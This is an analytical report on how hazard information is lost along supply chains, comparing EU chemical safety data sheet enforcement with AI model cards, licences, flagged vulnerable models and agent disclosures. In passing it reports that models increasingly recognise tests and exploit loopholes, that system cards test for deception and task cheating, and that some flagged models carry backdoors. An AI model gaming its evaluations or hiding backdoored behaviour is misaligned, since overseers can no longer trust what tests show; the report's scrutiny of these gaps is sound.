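For this to equal 0.52, p has to be about 0.175. Just over half of the companies could therefore have failed even if fewer than one in five sheets were defective, which is close to the rate in REF-1. Defects cluster in careless companies, so the true share of defective sheets was probably higher, up to 52 per cent if failing companies got every sheet wrong. The sheets could therefore have improved, stayed the same or got worse between REF-2 and REF-11.

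For REF-11, inspectors in 28 countries checked safety data sheets during 2023, the first year in which all sheets had to meet the new content rules. Iqbal (2026), in *1 in 3 EU Safety Data Sheets Failed ECHA's Compliance Check*, an article from a company that sells data-sheet software, reports that 903 of 2,528 sheets were non-compliant. The failures included cases in which the supplier had provided no sheet, about 4 per cent of those checked.

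Many suppliers had not caught up with the new rules. Of the sheets that needed information on nanoforms, 67 per cent did not give enough, and nearly half of those that needed information on hormone disruption lacked it. But the new rules do not explain all the defects. Inspectors judged some content incorrect or implausible in 27 per cent of all sheets, and the most frequent problem in the hazards section was a wrong or incomplete classification.

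ECHA believes that compliance has improved. Abdulqadir Suleiman, who chaired the REF-11 working group, compared REF-11's 35 per cent with 52 per cent in REF-2 and 48 per cent in another enforcement network's project about 20 years earlier. He credited REACH's common requirements and the industry's efforts, but said the comparison should be taken with "a pinch of salt" because the projects and the rules had changed. Maciej Baranski, who leads ECHA's coordinated enforcement work, was more critical, noting that inspectors keep finding the same basic errors after three decades of data sheets.

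Suleiman's caveat deserves more weight than the headline. Suppliers may well have improved, particularly because they had to meet stricter rules in 2023, but these projects cannot show that they did. A convincing test would apply the same checklist to comparable samples of sheets in two different years.

More recently, REF-12 covered imported chemicals and REF-13 covered online sales, where buyers may see only the advertisement before they order. ECHA's Forum, the network of enforcement authorities, completed REF-13 in November 2026. Blue Frog Scientific's *Selling Chemicals Online?* reports that most of the hazard information in online offers broke the rules. This result does not extend the series because it concerns advertisements rather than data sheets.

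### Out-of-date sheets and translations

In REF-11, 19 per cent of suppliers had no routine for updating safety data sheets and sending them to customers they had supplied in the previous 12 months. This figure does not measure how many sheets were out of date, because suppliers without a routine may still send updates and those with one may forget.

Hazard information often goes out of date because the registrant does not update it, and a distributor who promptly resends every new version cannot fix that. During REF-5, ECHA's staff found safety reports that registrants had not updated after the EU changed a substance's official classification. ECHA's report on 2021 to 2025, summarised by Certifico (2026), still lists a lack of timely updates to registrations among the main obstacles to managing chemicals.

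Only about one in five safety data sheets in American workplaces' libraries postdates OSHA's 2024 revision of its rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026). The older sheets are not necessarily wrong, since the revision did not change every product's listed hazards and suppliers of mixtures have until 2027 to comply. It is also unclear from the figure how often the supplier has not written a new sheet and how often the employer has not filed it.

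Some delays are legal. The EU has introduced new hazard classes, including one for substances that disrupt hormones. Stapelfeld (2026) explains in *CLP* that these became compulsory for new substances in May 2025 and for new mixtures in May 2026. Substances already on sale had until November 2026, and the original timetable gave existing mixtures until May 2028. A formulator may therefore learn from a supplier's sheet that an ingredient disrupts hormones, and lawfully keep selling an existing mixture without that classification for another 18 months.

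Labels may fall further behind data sheets. In November 2026, EU ministers approved a package of simpler rules that gives companies 15 months instead of six to introduce new labels, according to *Chemikalien-Omnibus* (Dobler, 2026). The package also postpones the revised labelling rules from 2028 to 2030, according to *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Companies must still revise data sheets without delay, so a drum's label could carry an older, milder warning than its data sheet.

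Correct information can also be lost if the sheet is not translated. In REF-5, 12 per cent of the companies that sold a substance in another country had not provided the sheet in that country's language. In REF-11, 5 per cent of the sheets supplied were in the wrong language. The second figure is lower partly because it includes sheets that never crossed a border.

Neither figure covers bad translations. Inspectors in REF-5 found some exposure scenarios available only in English, and others so badly translated that they could mislead the reader or introduce new errors. A worker who receives a sheet in an unfamiliar language at least knows that something is missing, whereas a fluent mistranslation gives no sign that anything is wrong.

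### How dilution removes a warning lawfully

A hazard can also be legally left out of the documents. EU law sets concentration thresholds below which an ingredient no longer affects the classification of a mixture. For a suspected carcinogen, the general threshold is 1 per cent. If an otherwise harmless mixture contains between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the supplier has to provide a data sheet only when a professional customer requests one. Below 0.1 per cent, the supplier does not have to provide one even on request.

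In a hypothetical example, one company sells a blue dye in this category as a 5 per cent concentrate. A second company mixes one part of the concentrate with nine parts of water and harmless ingredients, and a third dilutes that mixture tenfold again to make a cleaning fluid.

| Product | Dye content | What the EU rules require because of the dye |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 5% | Cancer classification, and a data sheet for every professional customer |
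| Intermediate mixture | 0.5% | No cancer classification, but a data sheet on request |
| Cleaning fluid | 0.05% | Nothing |

The third company may never learn about the dye unless it notices the statement on the packaging that a sheet is available and asks for it. Its own customers have no right to a sheet, even on request. In the United States, the intermediate mixture would still need a sheet that mentions the cancer hazard, because OSHA's threshold for including it is 0.1 per cent. The cleaning fluid would not need one there either.

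Leaving out ingredients below the thresholds is usually sensible, because dilution reduces exposure and a sheet that listed every trace ingredient would bury the important warnings. The thresholds work less well when a later user reverses the dilution. If the cleaning fluid dries on a machine and 98 per cent of it evaporates, leaving all the dye behind, the residue contains 2.5 per cent dye (0.05 ÷ 0.02), which is well above the threshold for a cancer classification. The person who scrapes it off has no document that mentions the dye.

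Inspectors would not record any of this as an infringement. The REF projects measure compliance, so even if every sheet complied, the results would not show how much hazard information the rules themselves had removed.

### Digital sheets and the abandoned REACH revision

One proposal for the long-planned revision of REACH was to require a digital format for the information in data sheets. Software could then transfer a hazard code or exposure limit from one company's sheet to the next without anyone retyping it, and alert customers when a value changed. This would help most with copying errors and out-of-date sheets. It would do little about the faulty safety reports that REF-5 uncovered, which companies already copied accurately, and it might spread them faster.

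The revision is not going ahead. The European Commission drafted a proposal in September 2025, but its internal review board rejected it the same month. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not reopen the law, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission plans instead to simplify REACH by amending its annexes. It also intends to strengthen border controls and market surveillance, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026).

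The Commission can still change data sheets this way, because an annex sets out what a sheet must contain. A compulsory digital format would be harder to introduce, because the main text of REACH lets suppliers provide sheets on paper or electronically, and the Commission probably cannot remove that choice by changing an annex.

As of late 2026, a supplier can therefore still comply by sending a PDF or a printout. The EU has made more progress with the data that its own authorities hold. EU Chemicals Platform's *Establishing a common data platform on chemicals in Europe* (2026) describes a regulation, in force since 1 January 2026, that establishes a common platform linking chemical data from ECHA and four other EU agencies. Formulators may eventually find the platform useful for checking the sheets they receive, but the regulation does not require suppliers to send those sheets in machine-readable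 form.

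## What published model documentation says about hazards

Most studies of model documentation measure whether hazard information is present but not whether it is accurate, because nobody keeps a record for AI models comparable to the official lists of carcinogens. An auditor who finds no cancer warning on a safety data sheet for vinyl chloride can point to those lists, which include the substance. A researcher can see whether a model card mentions hallucination, the confident invention of facts, but cannot look up how often the model hallucinates to check the card.

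### Why no reference list exists

Benzene is the same substance whoever sells it, so a government can classify it once and auditors can use that classification to check hundreds of safety data sheets. An AI model usually has one developer, and its next version may behave differently. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* counted about 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face in 2026, far more than any official body could test. The auditors of British cleaning products compared several suppliers' documents, but this rarely works for models because only the developer writes an original model card.

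Even developers lack a complete list of their own models' hazards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A laboratory could report every result honestly and still omit a dangerous capability that none of its tests revealed. This would be a source error, but no reader could detect it when the model card was published.

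Official bodies have listed the kinds of harm that models can cause. NIST, the US standards agency, lists twelve for generative AI, including help with weapons, invented facts and leaks of private data. An auditor can learn from such a list what to look for, but not which models have which hazards. If a model card doesn't mention a listed hazard, the hazard may not apply to that model. The developer of a speech-transcription model, for instance, may have good reason not to discuss biological weapons.

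Developers have not agreed on headings either. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the model cards they studied, including 97 for usage information. They conclude that no authoritative standard exists for these documents. Even with shared headings, an auditor would need independent knowledge of each model to tell whether the entries were true.

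Researchers have had more success checking performance claims, because they can run a model on the same task and compare the scores. A 2023 study of model reuse by Jiang and colleagues found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what others measured, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Claims about hazards can be checked the same way if the developer describes the test well enough for someone else to repeat it.

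### The 500 most downloaded models

Studies from 2024 found that developers describe their models' design and training more fully than their limitations. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All were open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and alter. Nearly all (498, or 99.6 per cent) had a model card of some kind, and 376 (75.2 per cent) had what the study calls safety-specific fields. A firm that builds on one of the other 124 may have very little hazard information to pass on.

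To see which hazards the cards covered, Chae and colleagues searched them for keywords they had drawn up for each of NIST's twelve categories. They counted a card under a category if it contained at least one of that category's keywords. Information security was the most common category, with 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with 256 and harmful bias with 183.

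Probably fewer than half of these developers discussed weapons of mass destruction, because the keyword list counts any word beginning with "capabilit" towards that category. It also counts "capabilities" and "availability" towards information security, and any word beginning with "environment" towards environmental impact. A developer who writes "strong capabilities in any software environment" would therefore score in three hazard categories without giving a warning, while one who writes "this model often gets medicine doses wrong" would score in none.

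### What a keyword count can show

The share of cards that a search matches depends on how many contain a real warning and on two error rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of cards contain a real warning about some hazard. The search finds 90 per cent of them, but it also matches 40 per cent of the cards that have no such warning. The share of all cards with a match is then

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.55

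By this count, 55 per cent of cards would appear to cover the hazard, nearly twice the true share. Researchers can correct for this by reading a sample of cards by hand and estimating both error rates. Chae and colleagues report neither rate. They also do not define safety-specific fields separately from the keywords, so the 75.2 per cent figure may have some of the same problem.

A card with no matches is more informative. The list is so broad that a developer who had written much about hazards would almost certainly have used at least one of the words, so a card with none usually contains little on the subject. Keyword counts can also help compare developers, although longer cards will contain more matches by chance. Cards from Meta and Google had many more keywords than those for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

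Keyword counts cannot show whether a warning is useful. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the developers had tested, how the model had failed or what kind of misuse would make it fail. The study does not count these disclaimers, so it is unclear how common they are. The warning "may produce inaccurate information", for example, covers wrong drug doses for children, but it gives an application firm no reason to test for them because it applies to every language model.

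In a position paper arguing for reform, Chae and colleagues conclude that current cards are insufficient and propose a separate safety card with more specific entries. Their conclusion rests more on the cards' vague disclaimers than on the percentages. It is still convincing, because anyone can open the cards and read the disclaimers.

### Closer readings of smaller samples

Mamirov and colleagues graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on whether they described each category of information in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test scores. About 65 per cent covered safety evaluation, and about 60 per cent covered bias and unsuitable uses. Much of the safety material was only mentioned, which supports the complaint about general disclaimers. The cards came from a deliberately varied set of models,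 so the percentages do not describe Hugging Face as a whole.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, looked at 18 popular model cards as a small part of a study of what makes models popular. A keyword check found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. One was the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, which has sections on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias.

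Twelve of the 18 cards (67 per cent) had such text, but the sample is so small that the share among popular models could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. The sampled cards were also unusually long, with a median of about 1,040 words, compared with 451 for all models in the group with the most downloads. Longer cards have more room for warnings, so the share among popular models may well be lower than 67 per cent.

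### Bills of materials for 97,940 models

The study of AI bills of materials covered far more models, taking in all 97,940 on Hugging Face that had more than 100 downloads. Its researchers used a program to generate a bill of materials for each model and counted which fields the program had filled, rather than reading the cards themselves.

| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Description | 99.99% |
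| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

A filled field can contain little information. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 had one with anything beyond placeholder text.

The zeros cannot accurately describe the cards. Stable Diffusion v1-4 almost certainly had enough downloads to be in the sample, and its card has a section on intended use. The program must have failed to extract such sections, and the researchers acknowledge that its limits may have affected which fields appear. The figures for limitations and safety risks are probably too low for the same reason.

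For a firm that relies on the generated list, however, a zero means that the information is missing. If a developer describes the intended use on the card but the program leaves the field empty, the information is lost in transmission between two documents about the same model, before any other firm has handled the model.

Among models whose developers had linked a research paper and named their training data, 49 per cent had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7 per cent of models with neither. Careful developers probably do all three, so adding a link to a paper would not by itself improve the warnings. Some entries may also be boilerplate. Among 2,216 models with a paper and named data but no licence, 84 per cent had an entry for limitations and only 7 per cent had one for safety risks, a pattern that could easily come from one template copied across many cards.

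The share of models with some hazard information is about 75, 67, 65, 17 or 10 per cent, depending on the study. The three higher figures come from small samples, two of them made up of popular models, and from definitions broad enough to include a passing mention. The two lower figures come from a much wider range of models and from a program that misses some hazard information. None of the figures measures how many models have adequate warnings, though that share is presumably smaller than any of the three higher figures.

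### Popularity and the length of cards

Chae and colleagues found no relationship between how widely a model was used and how well it was documented. Among their 500 models, downloads accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of keywords (R² < 0.01). The developer's identity was a much better predictor, because each company tended to write all its cards in a similar way.

In apparent contrast, Wu and colleagues found that more popular models had longer cards. Among 66,909 models, the median card in the most popular tenth had 451 words when models were ranked by downloads and 483 when ranked by likes, compared with about 230 to 240 for the least popular 80 per cent. An earlier study by Jones and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, also rated the documentation of the 1,000 most downloaded models higher than that of the 1,000 least downloaded.

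Both results can be true. The 500 most downloaded models are all extremely popular, and the differences among them may be unrelated to the gap between them and all other models. The studies also measured different things. A developer can double the length of a card without adding a warning, by including code examples and installation instructions that make the model easier to use and may well attract downloads. A fine-tuner choosing between two famous models therefore can't assume that the more popular one has the fuller safety section.

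### The large laboratories

Large laboratories have more staff to write documentation, and many other models are derived from theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for whether the company had disclosed a particular kind of information about its flagship model. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The average score was about 41, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14.

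Most of the indicators cover other topics, such as training data and energy use, so the total score is a poor guide to hazard information, and the results for individual indicators are more useful.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| The risks it considered during development | 9 |
| Safeguards it added after initial training | 8 |
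| Outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |

Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Customers of the others might learn that a company had considered a danger, but not how large it was. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks could be used against the company in court.

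The companies did better on instructions. All of them published permitted and prohibited uses, and on average they earned 75 per cent of the points for helping customers to reduce risks, compared with 32 per cent for the risks themselves. A chemical supplier that did the same would recommend gloves and forbid certain uses but leave much of the toxicology section blank. Its customers could follow the instructions but would struggle to judge whether they were enough for a new product.

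The fall from an average score of 58 in 2024 does not establish that transparency declined, although Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents it that way. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the rest stricter. The set of companies also changed, and two of the four new companies tied for last place.

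The conduct of particular companies is better evidence of decline. Stanford University recounts that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with the model card for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned the company. Companies also became less willing to submit reports for Stanford CRFM's index. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to do so, down from 74 per cent a year earlier.

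The scores may overstate how well the companies inform downstream firms. Companies could clarify or add to their disclosures after seeing their first results, and this raised the average score by almost 10 points. The additional information is public, but a fine-tuner who reads only the model card would not find it.

### Recent system cards

The latest edition of the index, from December 2025, covers models that were flagships in May 2025. Some companies have since published much more. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for four later models and for Llama 4, which the index also covers, and found wide differences in emphasis. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, with attacks staged by several outside organisations and tests for biological risk, hacking and deception. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most detail on how the whole system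 behaves, including how it acts as an agent and whether it tries to cheat on tasks. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 gave more space to energy use and compression.

Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated scorer that searches the web for documentation and has three language models vote on how complete it is. xAI scored about 80 per cent, although it had scored 14 out of 100 in the index and zero for risks. Part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in documentation, since the index assessed Grok 3 and xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The scorer also gives 45 per cent of its marks to safety tests and critical risks and very little to subjects such as energy use, so a company can earn many of the marks by documenting those two subjects, even if it discloses little else. The automated scoring may also be more lenient than the index's human scorers.

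Across the 50 models that the program scored, the largest losses were for deception, with 148 of 200 possible points lost (74 per cent), at four possible points per model. The models lost 62 per cent of the points for hallucination and 58 per cent for child safety. Hallucination, the hazard behind the invented drug doses, affects every language model to some degree, so a missing entry for it is much more likely to be a true omission than a missing entry for biological weapons.

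Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns several recent system cards into trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence and look for gaps. Detailed results are easier to check than a general disclaimer because another researcher can repeat a test and get a different number. In practice, repeating a test requires the original prompts and code, and in the 2025 index only IBM had published these for its risk tests.

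## What is lost between a model and the products built on it

A fine-tuner who publishes a new model usually publishes a new card with it. If the laboratory's card contains a warning about invented drug doses, the fine-tuner can repeat the warning, link to it or leave it out. The most direct way to measure the loss would be to list the warnings on many parent models' cards and look for them on the derived models' cards. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have instead compared the lengths of the cards, traced licence terms from models to applications, and counted the products that use models with known security flaws.

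### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and the text of every available model card. They reconstructed family trees from the tags that developers can use to name the parent of a derived model. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members in five generations. Eighteen descend directly from IBM's model (five fine-tuned, the rest quantized), and only two of those eighteen have descendants.

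Other trees are much deeper, with some models nearly 40 generations from the original. If, hypothetically, 95 per cent of warnings survived each handover, only about 13 per cent would survive 40 of them (0.95⁴⁰).

Derived models almost always had a card, although some cards were only a few characters long. Where both models in a pair had one, the parent's card was on average about twice as long, a difference of about 5,000 characters.

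About 30 per cent of derived models had cards with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found this wording among fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of extra numbers that adjust a model's behaviour) but not among merged or quantized models. They suggest it comes from the software packages developers use for fine-tuning. Such software can record the training settings it applied, but it has no information about what the model gets wrong. The card probably won't contain a useful warning unless the developer adds one.

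Derived models with the same parent also resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If fine-tuners had dropped details at random, siblings would have differed more from each other than from the parent, because two independent sets of changes would separate them instead of one. Fine-tuners evidently tend to make the same changes, perhaps because they use the same tools. If so, a warning missing from one model's card may well be missing from its sibling's card too.

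### From shorter cards to lost warnings

Hazard information is unlikely to shrink in proportion to the model card, which loses about half its length at each handover, because much of a laboratory's card has nothing to do with hazards. A fine-tuner who deletes the parent model's test scores and installation instructions may halve the card and keep every warning. Some deletions make a card more accurate. For example, derived models list far fewer languages than their parents, and a card for an English-only model doesn't need notes on Thai.

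A very short model card can also refer readers to a longer one. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, cites the card of a model derived from BERT, an older Google language model. The derived model's developer warned that "it may have the same biases embedded within the original Bert model". This one line covers every bias listed on BERT's card, but only for readers who open that card. If each card refers only to the one before it, a reader of a thirtieth-generation model's card might have to open 29 others to find the original warning.

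Wu and colleagues similarly recommend that a quantized model's card list the source model, the quantization method and the expected loss of quality. A customer of the hosting service in the drug-dose example could then at least find the fine-tuner's card.

None of this works if the developer does not name the parent model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 29.6 per cent of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared a base model. Many of the others are originals, but an unknown number are derived models whose developers left the tag empty. Laufer and colleagues could not place these in a family tree. Developers who skip the tag may well skip the warnings too, so the comparison by Laufer and colleagues could understate the loss.

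The tag doesn't cover some relationships between models. A developer can train a new model on text generated by an older one, or use the older model to grade the new one's answers. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem" because developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way. A firm that adopts the new model cannot tell whether the model's way of refusing requests came from the older one, and would not know which model's warnings to read.

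The averages are also hard to interpret. In a hypothetical set of ten pairs, nine parents have cards of 5,000 characters and one has a card of 55,000, while every derived model has a card of 5,000. The average falls from 10,000 to 5,000 characters, as in the real data, even though only one card is shorter. The real losses are probably more widespread, but the averages alone cannot show whether they are, or whether sample code has replaced warnings.

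The automatically generated text is better evidence of lost warnings than the difference in length, but it is still indirect, because some developers will have completed the card without deleting the phrase. Together, the two findings make it likely that many warnings disappear or are reduced to a link when someone fine-tunes a model, though they are not enough to estimate a percentage.

A researcher could fairly easily estimate how often a warning disappears between a parent model and a model derived from it, because Laufer and colleagues have published their data. A random sample of 400 pairs would give the rate to within about five percentage points. Deciding which omissions are losses would be harder, because a warning about the parent may no longer apply to the derived model. Studies that choose models for other purposes cannot provide this estimate. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026),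 for example, deliberately selected some popular fine-tuned models whose cards had safety notes and some whose cards did not, so its sample cannot show how common each kind is.

### Licence terms as a better-measured proxy

Licences are much easier to trace than warnings, because there are only a few dozen common ones and developers usually name theirs in a standard machine-readable field. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found that 73 per cent of models had a licence in the bills of materials generated for the study, far more than had an entry for limitations.

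Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parents and derived models and found a change in about 15 per cent of pairs. Most changes were from restrictive licences towards permissive ones, which set few conditions, or copyleft ones, which require modified versions to use the same terms. The licence for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, was one of those commonly replaced. It bans uses such as generating pornography, and anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a derivative has to include a copy of it. Developers most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, two permissive licences without such a ban.

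The 15 per cent figure probably understates how often developers drop restrictions, because many of the parent models had permissive licences with no restrictions to drop. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than to comply with the original terms.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models into finished applications. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for the names of 9,112 popular models and kept the 136,375 projects whose code loaded one of them. For each type of licence, the table shows how often an application had the same type as the model it used, and that type's share of all the licences in the projects.

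| Type of licence on the model | Applications with the same type | Share of all licences in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike (a weaker copyleft) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| AI licences with use restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The last column is roughly what we would expect if developers never looked at the model's licence. For permissive and AI licences, the two columns are almost the same. Permissive terms seem to survive well mainly because most developers choose a permissive licence anyway. Developers who use copyleft or non-commercial models appear to pay some attention to the terms, but most still choose another type of licence.

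Jewitt and colleagues classed 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and an application as violations of the model's licence. The rate depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences are compatible. It was 3.2 per cent under the European Union's rules and 1.1 per cent under those from an earlier study. They argue that the older rules miss the use restrictions in AI licences, which applications have to pass on. Switches from an AI licence to a permissive one make up 109,214 of their 128,568 violations. Without these, the rate falls to about 5 per cent, fairly close to the European figure.

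A more basic problem with treating these links as lost terms is that a program that loads a model by name does not necessarily contain the model. It may download the file from Hugging Face when someone runs it, and the model's page there still has the original licence. The programmer may have put a permissive licence on the code without meaning to change the model's terms. Whether the terms have been lost then depends on whether anyone who runs the program would think to check the model's page.

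### Copyright notices that should not change

The later audit by Jewitt and colleagues comes closer to measuring what happens to a piece of text. Permissive licences require people who redistribute a work to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 4,077 models with a permissive label, only 132 (3.2 per cent) had both in their files. The rest lacked at least part of the required text at the source, so nobody downstream could have preserved the missing part.

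The researchers then looked at 2,104 cases in which an application used a model that did have both. The application included the model's copyright notice in 121 of these cases (5.75 per cent). In a much smaller comparison one step earlier in the supply chain, 16 of 58 models (28 per cent) kept the copyright notice from a training dataset.

This design separates source errors from transmission losses, which few studies of AI documentation do. But the two rates cannot simply be multiplied, because one is measured per model and the other per use of a model. A single popular model can account for hundreds of uses, and one text-analysis model without the full licence text was used in 907 applications in the sample.

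The 5.75 per cent figure may also be too pessimistic. The researchers ignored capitals and punctuation but otherwise required an exact match, so an application that credited the model's developer in different words would count as a loss. All 2,104 applications also had the model's full name in their code, which is how the researchers found them. A programmer who reads the code can use that name to look up the original card, but the person using the finished product usually can't.

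### Why warnings may behave differently

Legal terms and warnings differ in ways that could make either more likely to survive. A copyright notice stays correct however much a fine-tuner changes the model, so leaving it out is always a loss, but fine-tuning can make a warning untrue, and removing it is then a correction. Counting every missing warning as a loss would therefore overstate how much hazard information is lost.

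Developers also have different reasons to keep each kind of text. Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences, whereas a fine-tuner usually has no comparable duty to repeat the parent model's warnings. This could make warnings even less likely to survive than copyright notices, although a warning can be useful to the fine-tuner's customers in a way that a copyright notice is not. Doctors, for example, want to know whether a model invents drug doses, so a fine-tuner that hopes to keep them as customers has a reason to tell them. General disclaimers may survive best, because they offer the developer some protection and are easy to copy.

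The licence studies are therefore good evidence that developers pay little attention to upstream documents, but they are not a reliable guide to how many warnings developers drop. The rate for warnings about drug doses could be higher or lower than the 5.75 per cent found for copyright notices.

Some licences require developers to pass on a model's warnings. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) says that the licence for the project's code-writing models requires anyone who shares a modified version to keep the model card and provide one of similar or better quality. If a fine-tuner ignores this and publishes the new model under the MIT licence, the next developer sees no obligation to keep the card. Licence drift can therefore cause warnings to disappear, as well as being a proxy for their disappearance.

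Use restrictions can also serve as crude warnings. A ban on giving medical advice, for instance, suggests that the laboratory does not trust the model to give it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found licences with behavioural restrictions on 12.1 per cent of Hugging Face models and open-source licences on 61.5 per cent. People who wrote new versions of the restrictive licences had added, removed and reworded clauses, so a fine-tuner who replaces one such licence with another may drop a particular ban without noticing.

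Some restrictions never reach the model card. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the cards or licences of the Qwen models among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Qwen models made up 19 per cent of that sample. A fine-tuner who copied a Qwen card and licence word for word would still not pass on the policy.

### Models flagged as vulnerable

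Unlike behavioural researchers, security researchers have a public list of specific models with known problems. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched for products that used any of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Products found |
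|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Public applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The flags concern security flaws. Some are for file formats that can contain code. The code runs as soon as somebody loads the model, and an attacker can use it to take over a computer. Others are for backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a particular input, or for unsafe operations that start while the model is running. The flags don't cover the accuracy of what a model tells its users, so a model may invent drug doses or get them right whether or not it is flagged.

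The study is relevant because behavioural warnings face some of the same obstacles. The flag is on the model's page, but a programmer can load the model with one line of code without visiting that page. In a closer analysis of 817 projects, Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of code that checked where a model came from or whether its file was safe. They identified 533 places where a program loaded a model with the relevant flaw in a way that could expose it. In 261 of these, the programmer had switched off an available safeguard or not switched it on.

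When someone reports a flaw in an ordinary software package, tools such as npm audit can alert programmers whose projects use it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equivalent tools for AI models either don't exist or are still immature. A laboratory that discovers a new hazard in its model can change the model card, but it has no comparable way to notify everyone whose program loads the model.

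A scanner flagged one sentiment classifier, a model that judges whether text is positive or negative, because its file could run harmful code. Nguyen and colleagues found the classifier in 449 GitHub projects and 82 public applications, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models. Only four of the 24 had switched to a safer file format, and the scanner had not checked most of the 24. Many of the models that kept the old format may therefore have inherited the hazard without the flag.

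For the same reason, the count of flagged descendants is probably too low. Only 43 of the 419 derived models had their own flag. A missing flag can mean that the fine-tuner removed the problem, that the scanner missed it, or that the model was never scanned.

The product counts need more caution. The flagged model with the most references on GitHub is a dummy that Hugging Face provides for testing software, and it appears in 350 projects. A reference in the code also doesn't prove that anyone runs the program or that an attacker could exploit it. But the researchers searched for exact names, so they would miss a program that assembles the name from parts or reads it from a settings file. Some programmers may also have added a model before it was flagged. The counts therefore show how widely flagged models have spread, but not how many people ignored a warning.

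### From model to agent

The final step is from a model to a product such as an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They searched public sources for 45 kinds of information about each one and gave the companies four weeks to correct the results.

Companies disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Nine companies published scores for their agents' abilities, so customers were more likely to learn how capable an agent was than how it had done in safety tests. Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, with 66 per cent of safety-related entries empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat agents.

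Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The companies behind all four also make the underlying models, so no information had to pass between firms. Most of the other agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers publish long system cards. The lack of a system card for these agents does not by itself show that the companies behind them received the warnings and failed to pass them on.

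The index cannot support this conclusion because it records only information about the agent itself and deliberately excludes information about the underlying model. A company that prominently linked to Anthropic's system card but published no tests of its own would still count among the 25. The figure therefore measures how many companies wrote new hazard information for their product, without showing how many passed on existing information about the model.

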